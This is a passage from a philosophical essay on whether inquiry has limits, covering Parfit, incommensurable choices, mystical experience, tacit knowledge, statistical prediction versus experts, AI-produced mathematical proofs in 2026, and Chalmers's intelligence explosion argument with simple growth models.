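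Others think that some reasons for having an end do not depend on what anyone wants. Derek Parfit imagined a man who dislikes pain as much as anyone, except that he does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. He has all his facts right and his preferences are consistent, but he seems to have a very good reason to choose the headache.

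A follower of Hume could object that the man is merely unlike the rest of us, and that no experiment could detect the reason he is supposedly ignoring. But followers of Hume routinely assume that people ought to believe what the evidence supports, and no experiment can show that either. Carroll's Tortoise is also unlike the rest of us, yet few people conclude that it makes no mistake. The comparison supports Parfit, though people agree much more about simple logic than about what to live for.

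Iwasa (2013), in *Moral Applicability of Agrippa's Trilemma*, argues that the trilemma makes it impossible to rationally justify any moral belief with real content. But the trilemma also applies to ordinary factual beliefs, such as beliefs about trains. Anyone who singles out ethics has to show that some reply to the trilemma, perhaps the appeal to experience, works for factual beliefs but not for moral ones.

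Ultimate ends would be beyond inquiry only if there were truths about them that no amount of thought could reveal. Neither Hume's argument nor Parfit's supports that. On Hume's view there are no truths about ultimate ends, and on Parfit's, careful thought can discover at least some of them.

### Playgrounds and fire stations

Suppose a town can afford either a playground or a fire station. The political scientist Henry Farrell uses this example in *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them* (Programmable Mutter, 2026), his review of the computer scientist Ben Recht's book *The Irrational Decision*. Parents may want the playground and shopkeepers the fire station, but even a single fair-minded resident could find neither better. The options do not seem exactly equal, because then adding one more swing would make the playground better, and she may feel that it does not. Philosophers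 call such options *incommensurable*. Perhaps one is slightly better and she cannot tell which, but it is hard to see what would make that true.

Reason can still estimate how many fires the station would prevent, and reject a plan that costs more and gives the town both a smaller playground and slower fire engines. Farrell quotes Recht's remark that "we can't optimize a trade-off". A computer can list the plans that no other plan beats on both counts, but it can't pick one of them unless it is given how much a playground is worth compared with a faster fire engine.

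Voting does not always settle the matter. Suppose the town is also considering a library, and three residents rank the options like this:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Playground | Fire station | Library |
| Ben | Fire station | Library | Playground |
| Carla | Library | Playground | Fire station |

The playground beats the fire station by two votes to one, the fire station beats the library, and the library beats the playground. Each resident's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle, like those of the man with the drinks. Better information might change someone's ranking. If it doesn't, the residents have to settle on a procedure, and a different procedure might have produced a different winner.

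### Mystical experience

In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), William James described what mystical experiences have in common. People who have them say that words cannot convey the experiences and that they felt like states of knowledge as well as emotion.

Words cannot convey the taste of coffee either, so the claim to knowledge matters more. But people can feel they have insight when they have none. After inhaling nitrous oxide, William James wrote down what seemed to him to be profound truths, including "What's mistake but a kind of take?" When he was sober, the notes looked like drivel.

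James thought that mystical experiences rightly have authority over those who have them, but that nobody else is obliged to accept what they seem to reveal. The first claim is doubtful, because mystics too need a way to distinguish insight from the effects of nitrous oxide. Another such experience is not much of a check. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to test a man's honesty by asking him whether he is honest. William Alston added that if crystal-ball gazing were reliable, one could use its own record to show this, but the same is true of any source, however disreputable.

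Alston also argued that nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them. He and other defenders of religious experience have asked why it should have to meet a standard that sight and touch do not. But sight and touch do face tests that they could fail. Someone who sees a step ahead may put her foot down and find nothing there, or her friends may say that they can't see a step. The senses usually pass such tests. Mystical experiences do less well on agreement, since some mystics report union with a personal God and others report that there is no God and no self. A believer could answer that God does not appear on demand, so nobody should expect the tests to work. Even if that explained why mystical experiences lack the support that such tests give the senses, they would still lack it.

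Some claims of revelation can be checked in ordinary ways. Followers of the American preacher William Miller predicted from the Bible that Christ would return on 22 October 1844, and the prediction failed. If a revelation has no observable consequences, inquiry may be unable to refute it, but then the believer has no way to find out if it is false. Someone choosing between two conflicting revelations also needs a reason to prefer one, unless she is willing to choose arbitrarily.

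### Tacit and local knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't say how they do it. Polanyi also described a rule that cyclists follow without knowing it, but memorising the rule would not stop a beginner from falling off. For a given angle of lean, a cyclist stays upright by steering into a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of her speed, so at twice the speed the curve needs to be only a quarter as sharp.

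The example shows that knowing a rule is different from having a skill, but not that the skill is beyond inquiry, since Polanyi could state the rule.

The economist Friedrich Hayek focused on knowledge scattered among many people. In a 1945 essay he gave the example of a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo ships would otherwise sail empty or half-empty. No planning office could collect all such facts before they were out of date, but prices let people use them anyway. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, whether or not they know that a mine has closed.

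Hayek's argument identifies a limit on what a planning office can know, but not on what a community can know, since the community uses the shipper's knowledge. With faster computers, the office could also collect more of that knowledge in time. Hayek's later work suggests a harder problem, that some of the information doesn't exist until people start to trade. A shipper may not know the lowest price she would accept for an empty hold until someone makes her an offer, so a planner couldn't collect that price from her beforehand.

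### Formulas against experts

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which Illinois prisoners would offend again after release. He gave each man a point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job, and added up the points. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how Burgess compared this method with two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists predicted that a man would keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for Burgess's formula. When they predicted a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the formula. The formula matched or slightly outperformed the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction, and it made a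 prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies comparing statistical rules with expert judgement and concluded that the rules are seldom worse than experts and often better. A later review by William Grove and colleagues covered 136 predictions. Formulas were better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, experts were clearly better in less than 6%, and the two were close in the rest.

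Recht thinks this result follows almost automatically from how the contest works. Suppose ten prisoners have identical records and three of them will reoffend. A forecaster who sees only the records can't tell the ten apart, so she gives each the same probability p of reoffending. A common penalty for a forecast is the square of the difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 if the prisoner reoffends and 0 if he does not. Her average penalty is then 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p². This is 0.3 if p is 0, 0.25 if p is 0.5, and at its lowest, 0.21, if p is 0.3. Her best forecast is therefore the rate at which such men reoffend. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of score fixes the best forecast.

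The calculation identifies the best forecast only after the outcomes are known. It doesn't show that a formula based on last year's prisoners will beat an expert at predicting next year's, because that depends on the two groups being similar. The studies therefore matter more than Recht's "almost by definition" suggests. He does warn that formulas become less accurate as people change, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they become ineffective within years.

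An expert can also predict better than a formula by using a fact that the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Meehl accepted that experts can spot such exceptions, but he thought that one should count how often they are right when they claim to have spotted one.

The psychologist Gordon Allport objected that statistics do not apply to individuals. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he wrote, each of them is still either certain to reoffend or certain not to. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill pointed out to doctors who argued this way that if every patient is unique, a doctor's own experience with past patients is no guide either.

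### Where optimisation works

*The Irrational Decision* takes this argument beyond prediction. According to a mixed review by the programmer Kun (2026), Recht thinks that mathematical methods suit problems with a clear, measurable and stable goal that people can express as something to optimise, provided the people affected agree that a solution of this kind is good enough. In BCG Henderson Institute's *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*, Recht discusses the problem of finding the cheapest diet that contains enough nutrients. The solution was flour, navy beans, cabbage and evaporated milk, and he says "You wouldn't call that a diet." The problem seems ideal for mathematical methods, and the mathematics was fine, but it left out most of what people want from food.

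These conditions do not guarantee that optimisation will work. Kun works on compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a computer. Speed, memory use and correctness are easy to measure, but optimising a whole program at once would take too long, so programmers use rules of thumb on one part at a time.

Farrell stresses that, if Recht is right, people and machines can be compared fairly only on tasks with clear outcomes and good data, which are also the tasks that machines can learn to do well. A machine could therefore outperform people on every available test and still be bad at work that nobody knows how to score. But without some way to judge success, nobody can show that human experts are good at that work either. Recht suggests that there are ways of knowing besides the usual scientific ones, but Kun complains that Recht never explains what they are.

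### Learning without written rules

A machine can learn a skill without anyone writing down the rules for it. No one has ever given a complete set of rules for telling a handwritten 4 from a 9, but programs trained on labelled examples read postcodes every day. Champion chess programs came from search, self-play and a great deal of computing power. As Kun recounts, attempts to copy the expertise of human players did not produce one. Polanyi's point that people cannot state what they know is therefore not evidence that a machine could not learn to do the same things.

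The range of usable data is also growing. Meehl thought formulas could help only if someone first put the facts into machine-readable form, and in 1986 he noted that computers could still barely recognise printed characters. Recht points out that language models can now process detailed medical records. He also writes that nobody knows how to turn "good driver" into a clean statistical outcome, but Farrell says engineers are making self-driving cars work in more and more places, although many unusual situations still cause trouble.

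One answer is that these systems still need a measure of success. Chess has a winner and a handwritten 4 has a correct label, but there is no agreed score for a prison sentence or a town budget. Companies that build chatbots partly avoid this problem by training them without defining a good answer. They ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the system to produce answers like the preferred ones. People also learn much of their judgement from examples and criticism. But a system trained this way learns the preferences of the people who rated its answers. If half of them want a playground and half want a fire station, it can learn that they disagree but not who is right, and better judgement could help only if one side were mistaken.

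A learned skill may also come without an explanation. People can train a network to read postcodes well and still not know what makes a 4 look like a 4. Researchers can study such a network, as they did with AlphaZero, but until they succeed, they have no theory of how it performs the task.

Fair Observer's *King Solomon's Secret Algorithm* (2026), a writer's conversation with a chatbot, offers the judgement of Solomon as an example of wisdom that nobody could formalise. Two women claim the same baby, and there are no witnesses. Solomon orders his men to cut the baby in half. One woman begs him to give it to the other, and he awards it to the woman who begged. The writer correctly observes that nobody had recorded the data Solomon needed, but Solomon got it by doing an experiment. The same threat would not work twice, because the next impostor would know to beg too. A rule copied from this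 case would therefore fail, but someone who understood why the threat had worked could think of another test.

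## What a case for a limit must establish

A long record of failure does not by itself show that a problem is impossible to solve. By 1835, people had long failed to learn the chemical composition of the stars and to square the circle, which means drawing a square with exactly the area of a given circle using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. The French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that year that people would never learn what the stars are made of, and scientists proved him wrong within 25 years. Squaring the circle turned out to be impossible.

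### Comte's stars and Lindemann's circle

Comte thought astronomers could work out the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the stars, but not their chemistry, because people can study stars only by looking at them, and he assumed that looking reveals nothing about chemistry. But sunlight spread out by a prism shows hundreds of dark lines, which Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped two decades before Comte wrote. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff, working with Robert Bunsen, explained that the lines appear because each element, as a gas, absorbs light of particular colours. Sodium, for example, produces a close pair of lines in the yellow. The lines therefore show which elements the Sun's atmosphere contains, and by 1864 astronomers had identified elements in other stars in the same way.

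A circle with a radius of 1 has an area of π, so a square of the same area has sides of length √π. Each step of a drawing with compass and ruler finds where lines or circles cross, so each new length comes from earlier ones by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing or taking square roots. Any length built from 1 in this way solves some equation made of whole numbers and powers of x, as √2 solves x² − 2 = 0. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π solves no such equation. If √π solved one, π would too, so no compass-and-ruler drawing can produce √π, however many steps it has.

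### Seven burdens

Comparing the two cases suggests what a complete case for a limit has to establish, and which mistake each part guards against.

1. The question has an answer. There is no largest prime number, so people who look for one and fail have not met a limit on inquiry.
2. The claim applies to a stated inquirer with stated tools. Lindemann's result covers anyone with a compass and an unmarked ruler. It is not a limit on geometry in general, because a wheel of radius 1 rolls a distance of exactly π in half a turn.
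3. The claim applies to a stated achievement. Otherwise people may use evidence that a theory would be baffling to argue that nobody will ever have it.
4. A proof or a tested mechanism establishes the barrier. Past failure alone would have supported Comte as well as it supported those who thought that nobody could square the circle.
5. No detour leads to the same achievement. Possible detours include approximations, instruments, new concepts, stronger axioms and machines. Comte overlooked an instrument.
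6. The argument does not rely on knowledge that, according to its own conclusion, nobody can have.
7. Something follows about what to expect or do. Otherwise the claim would survive whatever happened, and nobody could ever have a reason to give it up.

Whether an approximation counts as a way around a limit depends on what the limit is supposed to rule out. If we use 355/113 for π to construct a square with the same area as a circle of radius one kilometre, the sides will be less than a tenth of a millimetre too long. That is accurate enough for surveying, but Lindemann's result is about an exact square.

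A well-tested mechanism may also turn out to be a barrier that people can overcome. *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (Vlerick, 2017) describes experiments in which infants between three and eight months old looked longer when one object seemed to pass through another than when they saw something physically possible. This suggests that people are born expecting objects to be solid. Adults find it hard to think of a table as mostly empty space, probably for the same reason. But physicists worked out the structure of atoms, so the experiments show a bias rather than a limit on what people can discover.

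### Ruling out tools that nobody has invented

Boudry and colleagues set a very strict version of the fifth burden. They demand that pessimists show that no combination of aids to thinking, or "mind extensions", would bring people any closer to a solution. Vlerick sorts these aids into three groups: other people, including earlier generations; thinking tools such as language, logic and mathematics; and devices, from written notes to telescopes. Even 20 aids allow more than a million combinations, and Boudry and colleagues include aids not yet invented.

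The obvious objection is that nobody could meet this demand. Boudry and colleagues themselves say that people cannot know in advance which mind extensions they will develop. If pessimists could not meet the demand even when they were right, their failure to meet it would not be evidence that they were wrong.

A proof can rule out methods without listing them. Lindemann and Turing each relied on something that all the methods had in common, so Lindemann did not have to examine drawings one by one, and Turing did not have to see the programs that people would write after 1936. A pessimist about explaining consciousness would likewise need to identify a feature that every tool shares and that makes it useless for explaining consciousness. McGinn tries to do this by arguing that people can interpret what their instruments show only with concepts drawn from perception and introspection. This is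 the right kind of argument, although mathematical concepts seem to be an exception to his claim.

Insisting on a proof would also be unfair. Physicists are confident that no machine can create energy from nothing, although nobody has proved this mathematically or tested every possible design. They are confident because the conservation of energy has passed an enormous number of tests and applies to a machine whatever its design. A pessimist could reasonably offer evidence of this kind, such as a principle about how people form concepts that had correctly predicted which other theories they would fail to find, but no such principle exists yet.

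Requiring the pessimist to show that no combination of tools could bring us "any closer" to an answer is also too strict. We could make a great deal of progress towards an answer and still be unable to reach it. Du Bois-Reymond, for example, granted perfect prediction of the brain and denied only explanation. The pessimist therefore needs to rule out only the combinations of tools that would provide the answer itself.

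A failed argument for a limit doesn't show that there is no limit. Vlerick argues that because nobody can predict future tools, nobody can infer from human biology that some part of the world must remain unknown. That is correct, but for the same reason nobody can infer that the tools will be good enough. Vlerick also says that tools give people access to infinitely many possible representations of the world. This proves little, because an infinite set can still leave things out, as the set of even numbers leaves out the odd ones. Boudry and colleagues are more careful, and conclude only that pessimism is "premature".

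### Thinking about both sides of a limit

Some philosophers think that any claim of a limit to thought refutes itself. Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel objected to Kant's view that people can know things only as they appear and never as they are in themselves. According to Hegel, anyone who recognises something as a limit is already beyond it. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a similar worry in the preface to his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). The argument is roughly this:

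1. To draw a limit, one has to be able to think about both sides of it.
2. Nobody can think about what lies beyond a limit to thought.
3. So nobody can draw a limit to thought.

Wittgenstein concluded that one could draw the limit only in language, and that what lay on the other side would simply be nonsense.

The argument confuses thinking about something with knowing what it is like. Someone on a beach whose eyes are 1.7 metres above the sea can calculate that her horizon is a little under five kilometres away. She knows that she can't see the water beyond it, but not whether anyone is swimming there. Similarly, people can understand a question and know that its answer is out of reach. For example, they know that du Bois-Reymond had either an even or an odd number of hairs, and that no evidence remains to show which.

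Wittgenstein's worry applies to anyone who tries to give an example of a thought that nobody can think, but not to the general claim that such thoughts exist. Similarly, the philosopher among Nagel's nine-year-olds did not have to understand Maxwell's equations to suspect that he was missing something.

Boudry and colleagues make a narrower charge against McGinn. To know that people will never explain consciousness, they say, he would have to know the nature of consciousness, how the human mind is constituted, and why the two don't match. But on his own view, people can't know that much about consciousness. The charge is partly fair. Someone can know that a key is too big for a lock without understanding the mechanism inside, but they have to know the size of the keyhole. Similarly, McGinn has to know at least one fact about P, the hidden property that is supposed to explain consciousness: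 that no concept people could form would capture it. It is hard to see how he could learn this about a property that nobody has identified.

Boudry and colleagues find a more consistent version in Uriah Kriegel's 2003 paper. In this version, people do not even know why consciousness seems mysterious to them. This avoids claiming too much knowledge, but it does not identify the barrier, so the only evidence for one is that nobody has explained consciousness so far.

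Daniel Dennett remarked that anyone who frames a question as unanswerable sets off an inquiry that might prove them wrong. The inquiry might also prove them right. People who thought that nobody could square the circle framed the question exactly, which helped Lindemann confirm that they were right.

### How much a long failure proves

Suppose there are 100 unsolved problems, of which 10 are closed, meaning that people could never solve them, and 90 are hard but solvable. A century later, all 10 closed problems are still unsolved. If 45 of the hard problems are also unsolved, 10 of the 55 remaining problems are closed, or 18%. If only 9 of the hard problems remain, 10 of 19 are closed, or 53%.

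In general, if c is the probability that a problem is closed before anyone has worked on it, and h is the probability that a merely hard problem would still be open by now, then after a long failure the probability that it is closed is

c / (c + (1 − c)h).

How strongly the same failure supports a limit therefore depends on h. Boudry and colleagues say that scientific inquiry into consciousness has only just begun. If so, nearly every hard problem would still be open at this stage, and h would be high. If h is 0.9, failure raises the probability of a limit only from 10% to 11%. McGinn would also count the centuries of philosophy, and so choose a much lower h, which would make the failure stronger evidence.

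The starting probability that a problem is out of reach also matters. If only 1% of problems are out of reach, and one in ten solvable hard problems would still be unsolved after a long effort, then a long failure raises that probability to only about 9%.

Each century of failure to solve a problem counts as separate evidence that the problem is closed only if the centuries are independent. Say the problem starts with a 10% probability of being closed, and a solvable problem has an even chance of remaining unsolved each century. If the centuries are independent, a solvable problem would remain unsolved for five in a row only one time in 32, so five centuries of failure would raise the probability that the problem is closed to 78%. But people who wondered what stars are made of in the 1st century and the 17th failed for the same reason, because they had no way to read the chemical information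 in starlight. When every attempt lacks the same tool, many failures may be little stronger evidence than one.

The record of past predictions is also misleading. Anyone can refute an unproved claim of a limit by doing what was supposed to be impossible, as Kirchhoff did with Comte's. But if the claim is true and nobody finds a proof, it remains undecided. A list of settled cases will therefore contain plenty of pessimists who were wrong and hardly any who were right without a proof, even if most pessimists were right. Boudry and colleagues draw an optimistic lesson from ideas that once seemed incomprehensible and later became familiar, but those examples have the same bias.

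People often have to act before anyone has a proof. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine attempts to square the circle. Lindemann did not prove the problem impossible until 1882, but the Academy's members had read many bad attempts and had better uses for their time. Their decision was sensible even without certainty that the problem was impossible.

### Hard problems that fell in 2026

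In 2026, AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades, though some of the results have been checked much more thoroughly than others. Much of the checking uses Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

The best-verified case is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how far the number of primes differs from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted, and that several independently written checkers accept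 the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, if set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker processed the whole proof in under half an hour.

In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. International Business Times Australia also reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard thinks no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). So mathematicians with computers now have excellent grounds for believing the hypothesis, but nobody can yet explain why it is true.

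For about 90 years nobody could say whether the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion allow a smooth three-dimensional flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI-generated proof that they do. The proof allows an outside force to push the fluid, which the prize rules permit. It comes with a Lean version, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof differs from the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled", but promised an unhurried evaluation.

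In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result, one that involves no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that they had not yet released a data file that others need to check the claim. Neither result settles whether there is a limit to how far ahead weather can be forecast, which depends on how fast errors grow.

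OpenAI also released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, but they don't amount to 722 solved problems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, reports that the collection had already lost three papers to a sign error. For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

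Even when the code states a theorem, it may be the wrong one. The post gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Fermat meant positive whole numbers, but the Lean version is false because it includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. According to the post, there is no reason to think the remaining checks will fail, but as of November nobody had carried them out systematically.

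A claimed limit may also have been refuted. Nobody has proved the Exponential Time Hypothesis about 3-SAT, but Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results* notes that hundreds of papers have used it to derive limits on other computations. OpenAI says it has refuted the hypothesis and verified the proof in Lean. According to the Czech site Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker result than the paper, though still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who first formulated the hypothesis, are helping to organise the independent review. That review was unfinished in early November, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026).

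If the refutation holds up, computer scientists will have relied for 25 years on a limit that does not exist. Their papers will still be correct about what the hypothesis implies. But the limits they derived from it will have lost their support, and some may also be false.

These results suggest that h is often higher than people think. A problem can defeat excellent mathematicians for 90 or even 167 years and still be merely hard. Sometimes it stays unsolved because too few people have worked on it. OpenAI also claims to have a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists accepted the proof in November. It builds on work Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten as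 saying that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". Witten guesses that the other half of the problem, about the masses of the theory's particles, is still "pretty far off".

They don't rule out closed problems. A solved problem was never closed, and companies announce their successes but rarely list the problems their systems failed to solve. No one had offered a serious argument that the Riemann hypothesis was beyond people with machines, either. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes a March interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure it needed a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing kinds. If he was right, a missing concept can delay a solution for 167 years without putting the problem out of reach.

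It is also unclear how far these successes carry over to other subjects. A computer can check a mathematical proof that nobody understands, but no program can check whether a theory of consciousness is true. If an AI system produced the correct theory, people might be unable to tell it from the many wrong ones.

### Five claims scored

The table scores five claims from earlier sections against the seven burdens. The weather column concerns Lorenz's argument for a finite horizon, and the last column concerns the strong claim that nobody could turn expert judgement into a formal method.

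| Burden | Some truths are unknowable (Church–Fitch) | No program settles every halting question | No detailed weather forecast beyond about two weeks | People cannot explain consciousness (McGinn) | Nobody can formalise expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question has an answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Assumed: the link could be a basic law | Often, but not for every choice between values |
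| Stated inquirer and tools | Yes: anyone who does not know everything | Yes: any single program | Yes: anyone whose measurements contain errors | Partly: human minds, but perhaps not enhanced ones | Partly: people who write rules, but not clearly machines that learn |
| Stated achievement | Yes: knowing the whole sentence | Yes: the right verdict on every program | Yes: day-by-day detail | Partly: having the theory, or finding it intelligible | Partly: stating the rules, or performing the task |
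| Barrier established | Yes, though some philosophers dispute the proof | Yes, by a proof | Partly: the argument uses a simplified model | No: the premise about concepts lacks support | No: mostly past failure to write down rules |
| Detours ruled out | Yes | Yes, unless physics allows more than a Turing machine can do | Partly: better measurement cannot help if Lorenz is right | No: mathematics might supply the concepts | No: machines can learn from examples |
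| No forbidden knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Something follows | Little: no subject is out of reach | Yes: check particular programs, or restrict how people write them | Yes: forecast averages and probabilities instead | Partly: he predicts endless dispute, but does not count questions that science answers | Yes, but machines have already learned some skills that nobody could write down |

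## How limits would affect an intelligence explosion

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out the steps of Good's three-sentence argument for an intelligence explosion, so readers can see where a limit could interrupt them. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

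1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, and people will probably learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The second premise requires an improvable method of making minds. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds, but parents have no obvious way to make it produce geniuses. Programs and training methods are usually easier to improve.

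The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its makers, it can design a machine 10% more intelligent than any they could have designed, and each new machine can do the same. After 50 such steps, the last machine would be about 117 times as intelligent as the original human makers, if intelligence can be measured this way.

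Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three groups. *Structural* obstacles would break the chain of machines designing better machines: people might already be close to the highest possible intelligence, be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or find that each gain leads to a smaller one. A *correlation* obstacle would let machines keep improving at a skill such as programming without getting better at science or at making peace. *Manifestation* obstacles, such as a war, an energy shortage or a ban, would stop machines from using their ability to design successors. Chalmers thinks this last group is the most serious, and that the most likely obstacle is someone deciding against an explosion or preventing it.

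Among the structural obstacles, he worries most about diminishing returns. He replies that small differences in ability can make a large difference to results, as when Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. The example is weak evidence because Turing drew on other people's mathematics, and because it doesn't show how much harder each new machine would be to design than the one before.

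### How gains add up

Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 points to a machine's score on some scale of intelligence, and each later round adds half as much as the last. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and their total never passes 20. If each round instead adds 1.1 times as much as the last, the total gain is about 159 points after ten rounds and 11,600 after fifty, and it keeps growing until something outside the process limits it.

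Gains in intelligence can shrink from the start and still have a very high ceiling. If the first round adds 10 points and each later round adds 0.99 times as much as the one before, the total approaches 1,000 points. Some shrinking gains have no ceiling. Gains of 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on eventually pass any total, though they take 12,367 rounds to reach 100. So critics who show that returns diminish still have to show how fast. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, intelligence rises by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, and never gets more than about 21% above where it started.

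Each round also takes time. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", in which computers double in speed after two years. Because faster machines then do the designing, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. He says physics rules this out. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can approach infinity at a particular date only if the time needed to build the next generation shrinks towards zero. If each generation were ten times as capable as the last but took three months to build, machines would be 100 million times as capable after two years, which is still a finite increase. Ord thinks an explosion could easily be the early part of an S-shaped curve, which might still cover many orders of magnitude before it flattened.

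Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this flattening with a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. This number is the strength of the feedback from better AI to better research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, an improvement leads to larger improvements later, and when it is below 1, the effects die away. In one version of the model, capability x runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current research methods, and progress gets harder at the rate 2/(1 − x). If the feedback has a strength of 5, the number falls from 2.5 at the start to 1 at x = 0.6, so the self-amplification ends well before capability reaches the limit. A new scientific idea could move the limit and start the process again.

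### Which limits would matter

A universal limit restrains machines only when they get near it. Physics limits a kilogram of matter to about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, and a common rough estimate for a human brain is 10¹⁵. A limit about 35 orders of magnitude away would do little to prevent an explosion. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to stop close to the highest possible intelligence.

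Other universal limits are much closer to what people can already do. No machine, however clever, could predict whether it will rain in Oslo on a given afternoon next year if tiny errors ruin every such forecast within months. On questions like this, an intelligence explosion would leave machines only modestly ahead of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of politics is similar, although their prediction about persuasion has fared badly.

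Even a nearby universal limit need not get in the way of designing better machines. Turing's theorem rules out a method of checking every possible successor program, but a machine needs only one successor that works. Intractable problems are a more plausible obstacle, but only if designing intelligence requires solving their hard cases and approximate answers aren't good enough.

A limit that applied only to humans would widen the gap between people and machines. If McGinn is right about consciousness, a machine with different concepts might find the true theory but be unable to explain it to any human, just as no one could explain general relativity to Nagel's people with a permanent mental age of nine.

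A human-specific limit could also prevent an explosion from starting, because people have to build the first machine. But they don't need to understand what they build. Companies train neural networks by adjusting billions of numbers until the output improves, and nobody can fully explain how the resulting network works. A limit on people's ability to recognise an improvement would therefore matter more than a limit on their ability to understand it. Human limits could also slow an explosion if people insisted on checking each machine before it designed the next. In Burtsev's model, slow human review can reduce the share of each gain that reaches the next system.

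Some limits would hardly matter, because nobody's power depends on the answers. No machine will find out whether du Bois-Reymond had an even number of hairs if the evidence is gone. A machine could cure diseases or win wars without knowing why brain activity comes with experience. And if there is no fact about whether a town should prefer a playground to a fire station, a more intelligent machine won't discover one, though it might help the people who want the playground get it built.

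### Arguments that machines will not get far enough

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject Chalmers's first premise in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is a capacity of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex system that keeps changing as it interacts with its surroundings.
2. Nobody can build a mathematical model that predicts such a system accurately enough to reproduce what it does.
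3. Computers can run only mathematical models.
4. So no computer can have human-level intelligence.

The second step is plausible if the aim is to predict what a particular person will do. But a simulated brain only has to do what some intelligent person might do, even if the original would have done something else. Similarly, a weather model run for a month no longer matches the actual weather, but it still produces realistic storms and dry spells.

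Machines can also match an ability without modelling the brain that has it. AlphaZero did not model how grandmasters think, yet it became much stronger at chess than any person. Landgrebe and Smith's argument therefore blocks at most one route to machine intelligence. They also argued that machines would not master human language, a claim that already looks doubtful.

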